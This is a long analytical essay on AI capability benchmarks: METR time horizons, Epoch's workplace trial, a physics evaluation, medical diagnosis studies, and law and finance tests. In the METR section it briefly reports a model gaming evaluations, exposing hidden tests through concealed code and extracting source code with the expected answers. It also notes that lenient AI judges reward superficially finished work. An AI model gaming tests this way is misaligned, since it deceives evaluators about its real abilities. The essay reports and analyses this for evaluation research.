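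The summary of the October study gives no average score for employees. The designer's chart shows that a person could do that task well, but one chart isn't enough to tell how often a new hire would succeed with the same files, a single attempt and nobody to ask. If new hires averaged 95%, the models would be far behind them. If they averaged 75%, the models would be close to a new hire but still well below what Epoch is willing to publish. Epoch's practical conclusion would hold in either case, because it needs work that meets its standard, whoever does it.

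Epoch could find out by giving each task to an employee who had not worked on it before. That would take a lot of staff time, but it would add only 11 deliverables to the 66 from the six models. Graders could then mark all 77 without being told who made them. They would still recognise some of the models' work, especially in graphic design, where they know their colleagues' style.

Staff who know which work came from AI might grade it harshly because the model is being tested as a replacement for them, or leniently because they are impressed that it got so far. Neither bias seems likely to explain the main result. An experiment has failed if its supposed discovery is just an effect of its runs being cut off, no matter who designed it, and Epoch was willing to let a model make basic charts once it could.

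### How much can 11 tasks show?

Eleven tasks in five areas is about two per area. That is enough to find serious weaknesses, but not to estimate how often models succeed. Even if a model failed all 11, its true success rate on similar work could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

or 24%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the tasks are a random sample of Epoch's work. Ho deliberately chose difficult ones for the February trial, and a sample chosen that way would make AI look less useful than it is over a whole week.

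Epoch is also an unusual employer. Its staff study AI, so they know better than most people how to set up a model and where to look for its mistakes. Much of their work concerns recent developments that a model may not have learned about in training. But they work mainly at a computer and publish many of their results, so a model has many examples to learn from, far more than a hospital or a law firm could offer. The researchers therefore conclude only that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch." To address this, Ho suggests that economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others repeat the exercise with three of their own regular tasks.

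Because Epoch publishes so much, answers to its tasks may also leak. Ho thought a leak was unlikely for the GATE page because Epoch had kept the code private or shared it with only a few collaborators. The finished article was already online, so Ho told Claude not to look at other Epoch posts. Leaked answers can't explain why models failed, but they could be the reason a model succeeds later. If Epoch reuses tasks from one round to the next, it will need some new ones to show that a model has improved at the work in general.

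### Is unfinished work useful?

Hong and colleagues suggest that their results may explain why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores. A deliverable that meets 65% of the criteria still needs a person to find and fix every mistake. Once a model reaches 100% on a task, people will hand that task over to it, and the economic effect will be much larger. This fits with Epoch AI's polling, cited in its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, which found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

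The threshold is probably less sharp than that. Suppose a research report takes an employee ten hours. If checking the model's draft takes two hours and fixing it takes four, the employee saves four hours on work that failed the rubric. If fixing it takes nine, the employee loses an hour compared with starting from scratch, which Ho preferred to do with Claude's article. Two drafts with the same score can take such different amounts of time to fix if one has a few easily corrected mistakes and the other relies on a misread experiment. Epoch could measure the difference by timing employees as they finish the models' drafts.

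Epoch itself also began using AI for charts before the model was perfect. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart most of the time, which was enough for basic charts because a person can quickly spot a bad one and ask for another.

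## Does progress on automatically checked tasks carry over to judgment?

On Epoch AI's own work, the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worse when they had to use judgment. METR found a similar split in November 2026. The length of software task that the best models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, but when models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Models seem to be getting better at judgment too, though nobody has shown that they are improving at it as quickly.

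### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR pays people to do the tasks. They specialise in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. They generally work from the same instructions as the AI agents and as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. Each agent then tries every task six times, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

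METR next fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and for a given β, a more capable agent has a higher α. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

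Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks that take people 32 minutes and 20% of those that take 512 minutes. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, a 16-fold drop. Getting from 32 to 512 minutes takes four doublings, and on the curve the odds fall by the same factor with each doubling, so each one halves the odds.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
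|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 512 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent's 50% horizon is 128 minutes, while its 80% horizon is only 32 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take a person, and the agent is usually several times faster.

At its 50% horizon, an agent is also much more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its success depends on more than a task's length.

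### How precise are the horizons?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* test (January 2026) has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to over 12. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

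The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In late November the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed much more. For instance, accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's method ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

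An error like that multiplies all the horizons by the same number, so it doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate the newest models' horizons. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

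Nguyen and Fithian examined whether the time a task takes humans is a sensible measure of its difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the log of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape, and their version predicted results better on held-out tasks. The straight line was about right for most task lengths, but the relationship was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Current models are well past that flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

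Their results support using the time a task takes a human to measure how hard software tasks are for AI. In other kinds of work, longer tasks may not be harder for AI, and on the Remote Labor Index, longer freelance projects were no harder.

Cheating is a more recent problem. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests open models, looks for a hosting company that retains no data. This closes one route for leaks, but an agent can still find the answers during the test. In June METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task the model revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such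 runs.

### What happens when tasks get messier

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. Transformer notes that METR's researchers listed automatic scoring among five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones.

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues tested whether agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point on their 16-point messiness scale was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But agents were improving at similar rates on the tidier and the messier tasks, so there was no sign that progress had stalled on the messier ones, at least when they were only moderately messy.

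In later work from 2025, METR found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source software projects and passed the automatic tests on about 38% of them. None of the solutions that reviewers examined was fit to add to the project as it stood. Code can pass the tests but lack documentation or be too badly organised for other programmers to maintain. The model is long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents would pass such a review, but they show how far a test score can exceed the share of usable work.

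Stronger models have had related problems. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. In November METR (2026) published a similar assessment of Mythos 5.2. METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had the chance to edit the text of that assessment before METR approved it.

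### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version of the time horizon graph. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

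The length of the tasks that AI models can complete, known as their time horizon, has continued to grow exponentially. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. In METR's original graph, from March 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months, or a little more than threefold a year.

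The working-week figure is rough. If METR's human times were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR chose its new judgment tasks because they matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a good test of judgment because an evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong ability or contain a loophole that lets an agent pass without doing the work. An evaluation's value also depends on what METR already knows and wants to find out.

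METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can be competent enough to reach the bar without being one METR would pay for. Faisal describes the same update as showing that no model cleared the bar, so Opus 5.5 passed narrowly at best. How bad it is to produce no useful designs also depends on how often a METR researcher's first draft would be useful, and most organisations discard many of their own staff's ideas.

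In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably drew on LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety that it had already used in its September 2026 evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The human comparison makes this result easier to interpret than the one on evaluation design. But the right answers in a test like this come from people's ratings, so a model that saw a flaw the raters had missed would lose marks for it, which matters more as models improve.

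Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. A rating that rises from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year indicates progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. The grades could also drift if researchers come to expect more of AI.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The tasks METR has added so far concern AI research, though, and a model that designs poor evaluations might still give sound advice about a lease.

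### New physics problems with checkable answers

Unfamiliarity with judgment tasks is unlikely to explain these failures, because a model can do well on problems it has not seen before. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 research problems in theoretical physics with unpublished answers. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them.

The researchers asked experts for the hardest problems they had with a known answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. They did not exclude problems that AI could solve. Many contributors modified a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asks for the answer in four. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to redo the calculation, and the researchers estimate that other specialists would have needed several. Two weaker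 agents, running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the right formulas but did not adapt them to four dimensions.

To avoid relying on an LLM judge, the researchers supplied values for the quantities in each problem, so that nearly every answer became a number or a short series of numbers. Agents could search the web and write programs. Astra's attempts cost an average of $2.33. Astra failed only one problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The problem uses some standard terms in unusual ways, and no agent solved it.

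At first Astra seemed to have failed several other problems. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. If they rechecked only the answers that differed, they could have favoured Astra slightly, because they would have missed any mistake it shared with an expert. But two people rarely arrive at the same wrong number independently, and there is little reason to expect an expert and a model to do so.

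Leakage probably doesn't explain the score either, though Chandra and colleagues can't rule it out because some contributors had used AI while working out their solutions. Astra solved 46 problems without web access, so it can't have looked up most of the answers. The researchers infer that it has memorised much of the physics literature, which would help with methods more than with new results. They ran each agent only once. With 49 successes in 50, the 95% interval for Astra's true success rate is about 89% to almost 100%.

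Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents now calculate as well as world experts, even in the experts' own specialities, though they did not test any people on the problems. They don't think this makes the agents good physicists, because a physicist first has to decide which questions about a theory are worth asking and then turn one of them into a calculation. In their experience, agents that propose their own problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They say that they cannot quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences. But they had just watched a model solve almost everything they gave it, so they had no obvious reason to underrate it.

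### Why would judgment lag behind?

The usual explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. For a programming task, a program can score 10,000 attempts cheaply and quickly. On GDPval, an expert took over an hour to make each comparison. At that rate, scoring 10,000 attempts at a task like the board paper about the lease would take one expert five years of full-time work. For a decision such as which research direction to pursue, even an expert may have to wait months to find out whether it was right.

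Developers can use an LLM judge instead, but then the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. The LLM judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on the Remote Labor Index was lenient, and training against an equally lenient one would reward work that merely looks finished.

Epoch AI has some evidence that progress follows the focus of training. The speed-up it found in programming and mathematics did not appear on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, too little to detect a change reliably. A program can also score WeirdML's results, so slower progress there would suggest that developers' priorities matter but would not show that judgment is harder to train.

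### Is judgment a few years behind or on a slower path?

Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving quickly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. In Todd's view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and some of what a model learns from checkable tasks carries over to harder-to-verify ones. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

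LMCA is Todd's first example of rapid progress. METR's result doesn't contradict it, because a model can improve quickly and still do worse than people. The improvement in evaluation design over the past year also fits Todd's view.

A large gap between the two kinds of work wouldn't refute Todd's claim either. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-year lag is between six and seven doublings, or a factor of about 100. A model that could do a 40-hour programming task would then manage only about 24 minutes of judgment work, even if it was improving equally fast at both. A growing lag would count against Todd's claim, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) infers one from company data on internal work.

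Todd also suggests that a more efficient learning algorithm could close the gap much sooner, and that finding one is probably a verifiable task. This part of the argument is weaker. A program can check whether a new algorithm learns mathematics from fewer examples, but researchers would need a good measure of judgment to find out whether it also learns judgment faster. METR is still trying to build one.

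Evaluators could tell a constant lag from a growing one by giving each new generation of models the same private judgment tasks. They could mix in deliverables from older models and from people without telling the graders which is which. If the graders had become stricter, the old deliverables would get lower marks than before. Evaluators could also write a tidy and a messy version of each task, as OpenAI did when it shortened GDPval's requests. If skill at tidy tasks carries over, scores on the messy versions should follow much the same path a few years later. Otherwise, they will barely move even as models reach full marks on the tidy versions.

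Neither comparison would show why judgment had improved, because developers train their models on both kinds of task. A developer could find out by training a copy of a model only on problems that a program can check, and having experts grade its judgment before and after. The closest evidence so far comes from Spiesberger and colleagues' much smaller experiment on leaked test questions, where practice on one benchmark's type of problem mostly did not help with related ones. Todd could fairly reply that the experiment used a narrow set of problems and little training, while the leading developers train on a huge variety of tasks.

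## What do tests in medicine, law and finance show?

Few tests of professional work measure how well professionals themselves do. One exception is a Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which an AI system and a group of physicians worked through the same kind of simulated case. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the AI found the expected diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases, while physicians who could consult textbooks and online references found it in 36%. Most of the main tests in law and finance lack such a comparison, so their scores are harder to interpret.

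### How the simulated cases worked

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that medical AI models usually receive a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once. Microsoft's test, SDBench, instead starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and antimicrobial drugs haven't helped. The physician or AI must decide what to ask and which tests to order, then commit to a single diagnosis.

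*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, describes the method. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and gives a finding only when someone asks for it specifically, so a request for "blood work" is too vague. If the file doesn't contain a test result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the rest of the case. It originally answered "Not Available", but this revealed which lines of inquiry the patient's own doctors had not followed. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

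Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the correct one and marks it from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. In the 2025 version, the judge and Microsoft's best system both ran on OpenAI's o3, so the marks might have been biased in that system's favour. To check, Microsoft's physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 made by people. They disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those they thought the mark was too low.

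Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five physicians. One ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two track costs and check the reasoning for consistency. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology column, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. After finding that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, MAI-DxO proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

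The same article gives results for the 304 hard cases, which come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The costs are estimates of US prices for the visits and tests.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

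Without references, physicians scored only 22%. On 325 more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Most of the AI's lead comes from the underlying model. The panel of five added 4.3 percentage points to GPT-5's accuracy, or about 13 of the 304 cases, though it also cut the cost by about a third. With a spending limit, the system was more than twice as accurate as the physicians at less than half the cost. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these results probably understate what the best current models could do on the same cases.

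### Were the physicians at a disadvantage?

In the 2025 version, 21 physicians from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience took the test. They used the same gatekeeper as the AI and could order as many medical tests as they liked.

But Nori and colleagues asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A hospital doctor with a baffling patient would take more time to think or ask a colleague. The physicians also could not use search engines or other outside sources, because the researchers feared they would find the published cases online. The later study let physicians use references, which raised their accuracy from 22% to 36%. More time might have raised it further, but their accuracy would have to more than double to match the AI's.

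The choice of physicians matters more, because 17 of the 21 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. A primary care physician who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to a specialist rather than finish the diagnosis alone. Nori and colleagues compared the system only with individual physicians, but they ask whether a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists would be the right comparison.

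The published cases also set an upper limit, because participants could at best match the answer that doctors eventually worked out, often with more time and more specialists than the test allowed. The 83% therefore shows that the AI is much better than one generalist at reconstructing what a good hospital found. The test didn't include specialist teams, so it can't show whether they would do better or worse than the AI under the same conditions.

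How physicians compare with AI also depends on how much of the work a test includes. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports on a separate study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The cases included real patients the hospital had already treated. The researchers compared diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission, according to The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*.

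The AI outscored physicians in both studies, by 12 points in the Harvard study and by 33 on Microsoft's emergency cases. In the Harvard study, the model received a profile and history that somebody had already collected. In Microsoft's, participants had to ask for the information, so a physician who forgot one question could miss the diagnosis. The physicians, models and marking also differed, so comparing the two leads can't establish how much of the AI's advantage comes from asking better questions.

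### Could the AI have remembered the cases?

The hard cases appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025. They are behind a paywall, but a developer might still have trained on them, and other websites may discuss them. A model that recognised the case of the patient with scurvy could recall the diagnosis instead of working it out.

To check for memorization, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases appeared after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. The AI systems did at least as well on the new cases as on the 248 older ones, and the researchers conclude that memorization does not explain the results.

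That is good evidence against a large effect. With 56 cases and an accuracy of about 80%, however, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the new and old cases is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 56 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 248) ≈ 0.116

or nearly 12 points. Leakage could have added several points to the scores on old cases without showing up. The newer cases might also have been easier, which would hide a benefit from memory. The physicians' results can't settle this because they attempted only the new cases.

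The check also covered models available in mid-2025, such as o3, but not GPT-5. A later model may have trained on cases that were new to its predecessors. Still, leakage would have to account for 47 points to explain all of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians with references, far more than is consistent with the check's results for the earlier models.

The emergency cases offer some independent evidence. They come from anonymised hospital records. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, that anyone who wants the records must obtain credentials, complete training and accept a data use agreement. Copies are therefore much less likely to be on the public web. MAI-DxO still led physicians by 33 points on these cases.

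Physicians scored 11 points higher on the emergency cases than on the NEJM cases with references, as one would expect if the emergency cases were easier, but MAI-DxO scored 3 points lower. Memory of the NEJM cases could explain this pattern. The emergency records could also explain it, because they resemble discharge summaries, which leave out many details, so the gatekeeper has to invent more of the results. The recorded diagnoses may also be less certain than those in a leading journal. A test with newly published NEJM cases would help to separate these explanations.

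Future models will need such a test anyway, because the existing cases will all be older than their training cutoffs. The journal published 304 suitable cases in about eight years, or fewer than 40 a year. If a model diagnosed 83% of 36 new cases, the margin of error would be about 12 points. That is precise enough to confirm that the model beats a generalist by a wide margin, but not to rank two good models.

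### What a simulated case leaves out

SDBench keeps a difficulty of real diagnosis that most tests remove, because participants must ask a gatekeeper for the relevant facts. But the gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, while a real patient may misunderstand the question, forget when the pain began or hide how much they drink. Physicians taking the test also cannot see a patient, so they can't notice something they had not thought to ask about.

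In addition, every patient in the NEJM set has something wrong with them. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives, cases in which a system diagnoses a disease that the patient doesn't have. Suppose that a clinic sees 1,000 tired people, and 10 of them have a rare and serious disease. A system finds it in 8 of the 10, but also wrongly suspects it in 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. Only

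8 / (8 + 50) ≈ 14%

of its warnings are then correct, and the rest lead to worry and perhaps a biopsy. The 5% is invented, because SDBench can't supply the real figure. A system that has learned to look for exotic explanations might do very well on journal cases and still be a nuisance in an ordinary clinic.

The simulation puts a price on each investigation but leaves out pain, risk to the patient and the wait for results. For a patient who is deteriorating, a cheap test that takes a week may be worse than an expensive one that takes an hour. The simulation also omits treatment and the conversation in which a physician explains the options and finds out what the patient wants. Its results can therefore support the claim that AI diagnoses difficult written cases better than generalists do, but not a claim about patients' health.

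Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, where researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. EconoTimes reports that the company has given no start date.

### Law and finance: how far from the answer key?

In law and finance, benchmark-makers usually ask experts to write both the tasks and the grading rubrics, and test only AI models. APEX (the AI Productivity Index) is a well-known example. Its maker, Mercor, recruits professionals to produce training and test material for AI developers. APEX covers four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, lawyer at a large firm, and primary care physician. Professionals with experience in these jobs wrote the tasks and rubrics, and a language model grades the answers.

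Mercor keeps 400 cases private, 100 for each job, and has published another 100 as examples. GPT-5 led an early version of the 400-case test in 2025 with 67.0%. That score is now out of date, and it is still hard to interpret because Mercor did not report what a banker or lawyer would score on the same cases.

Scale AI's PRBench, also from 2025, is larger and fully public. A group of 182 professionals wrote its 1,100 law and finance tasks and 19,356 scoring criteria, nearly 18 per task. Since anyone can read the tasks and criteria, a high score from a new model would be weak evidence unless the evaluator had checked for leakage. At launch, the best models scored 39% on the harder finance tasks and 37% on the harder legal ones. Those scores are also out of date, and PRBench likewise tested only models.

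$OneMillion-Bench, from March 2026, extends the method to 400 tasks in law, finance, healthcare, industry and natural science. The agent has to find authoritative sources and reconcile conflicting evidence, which makes the test more like the board paper about the warehouse lease. Graders use rubrics that cover facts, logic, practical feasibility and compliance with professional rules, so they can catch a recommendation that is well argued but illegal. But the score measures how much of an expert's list the agent covers, and the expert wrote that list knowing what the task was meant to test.

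SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, took a more commercial approach with GDPx in November 2026, choosing the fields for its 206 tasks by their economic value. This suits an analyst who wants to know where companies might spend money on AI, because a gain in a large, well-paid field matters more for that purpose than the same gain in a small one. It is less suitable for judging professional work in general, because a field's value can come mainly from client relationships or legal responsibility, which a set of tasks can't capture. With 206 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points overall and much larger for any single field.

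When a benchmark reports no human score, people tend to treat 100% as the professional standard. For example, a lawyer might write a question about a disputed contract and list 20 points that a good answer should make. A model that makes 13 of them scores 65%. That score would put the model slightly ahead of other competent lawyers if they average 12 points without seeing the list, but far behind them if they average 19.

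The Microsoft study shows how badly a reader could misjudge a score seen on its own. MAI-DxO's 83% was more than double the physicians' score, but someone who saw only the 83% might think it fell somewhat short of a physician. A generalist's 36% would look like incompetence to anyone who didn't know how unusual the cases were. A model's 37% on hard legal questions may likewise reflect how unusual the questions are, or lawyers might find most of them routine.

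The opposite mistake is also possible. GPT-5.4 met more than half of the criteria on BankerToolBench, yet bankers judged none of the benchmark's AI deliverables fit to send on without changes. A professional who met the same share of criteria might have met the important ones. Evaluators therefore need to know which criteria professionals miss, as well as how many.

### When lawyers take the same test

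Lawyers have occasionally taken the same test as AI. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, compared several legal AI products with practising lawyers on seven kinds of task. The lawyers did better than the products at marking up contracts and at research in company filings, and matched the best product at putting events in chronological order. On each of the other four tasks, which included answering questions about documents and summarising them, at least one product beat the lawyers.

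The models behind those products are long out of date, so the results can't show how lawyers compare with AI now. They do show why a single average for "law" can mislead, because AI was ahead at finding clauses in a contract well before it was ahead at deciding how to change them. Marking up a contract also requires more judgment, since the lawyer has to consider what the other side will accept.

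There is less comparable evidence for finance. GDPval compares AI with professionals in both fields, including financial analysts, but it published only five tasks for each occupation. Even a small study could be useful. If 20 analysts each answered 10 of APEX's investment banking cases, each of the 100 cases would have two human answers. Graders could mark these with the same rubrics used for the AI answers, without knowing which came from people, and the existing model scores would be easier to interpret. The analysts would need the same files as the AI and a realistic amount of time, since rushing them would make the AI look better by comparison.

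### Test-makers that sell training data

Mercor, Scale AI and Turing (the maker of CEO Bench) all build their tests from the same kind of expert work they sell to AI developers. This overlap is reasonable because writing a realistic legal or financial task requires experienced professionals. These companies already employ thousands of them, whereas a university team would struggle to recruit 182.

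The overlap also creates two opposing conflicts of interest. Low scores help the company sell training data by showing developers that their models lack the expert knowledge it offers, so the company might prefer strict rubrics or unusually hard cases. After developers have bought the data, rising scores help the company by showing that the purchase worked. Neither incentive proves that a company has distorted its test, but a human baseline would reveal a rubric so strict that working lawyers fail it.

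Keeping the test cases private doesn't stop developers from buying practice tasks written by the same experts. Test-makers could reduce the problem by using different experts for tests and training data, and by disclosing which of the tested developers are their customers.

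## What does the use of AI in actual jobs show?

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, its AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention. Leaked answers can't explain results like this. When a researcher asks an agent why this morning's training run crashed, nobody has written the answer down yet. Looking up a fix online is a legitimate part of such work.

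Success rates at work are even harder to interpret than test scores, because people choose which tasks to delegate. An analyst might have 60 routine tasks and 40 difficult ones. A model succeeds on 80% of the routine tasks and 20% of the difficult ones, so the analyst delegates only the routine work and sees a success rate of 80%. A better model still succeeds on 80% of the routine tasks but now on 40% of the difficult ones, and the analyst delegates everything. The success rate falls to 64% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40%), even though the model has improved.

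People also correct AI's work before others rely on it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on October 6. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Anyone who reads the current versions sees the corrected work. In addition, most of the detailed data on AI at work comes from companies that sell AI.

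### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November 18, covers the company's own use of coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise doesn't measure the models' improvement alone.

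According to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September, the company judged success by having an AI agent classify the outcome of each session, and it left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed many of the messiest tasks, since a poor research plan is harder to recognise than a program that crashes. OpenAI has since updated its method.

The September report also found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who steers an agent away from a bad approach may be happy with the result, but some of the judgment behind it is the researcher's.

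Agents' success varied a lot by type of task. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. These results don't fit the common view that AI is better at coding than at judgment. The coding tasks may have been longer, or harder in some other way.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced up to August. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, the researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

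OpenAI also reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the company's public prices. This is weak evidence of quality, because usage also rises when an agent makes no progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. This shows that users became more ambitious, but not how often the agents succeeded.

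According to the September report, several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers could still have asked a person, so many of them evidently found the help of AI agents good enough for this kind of problem.

### Do benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work?

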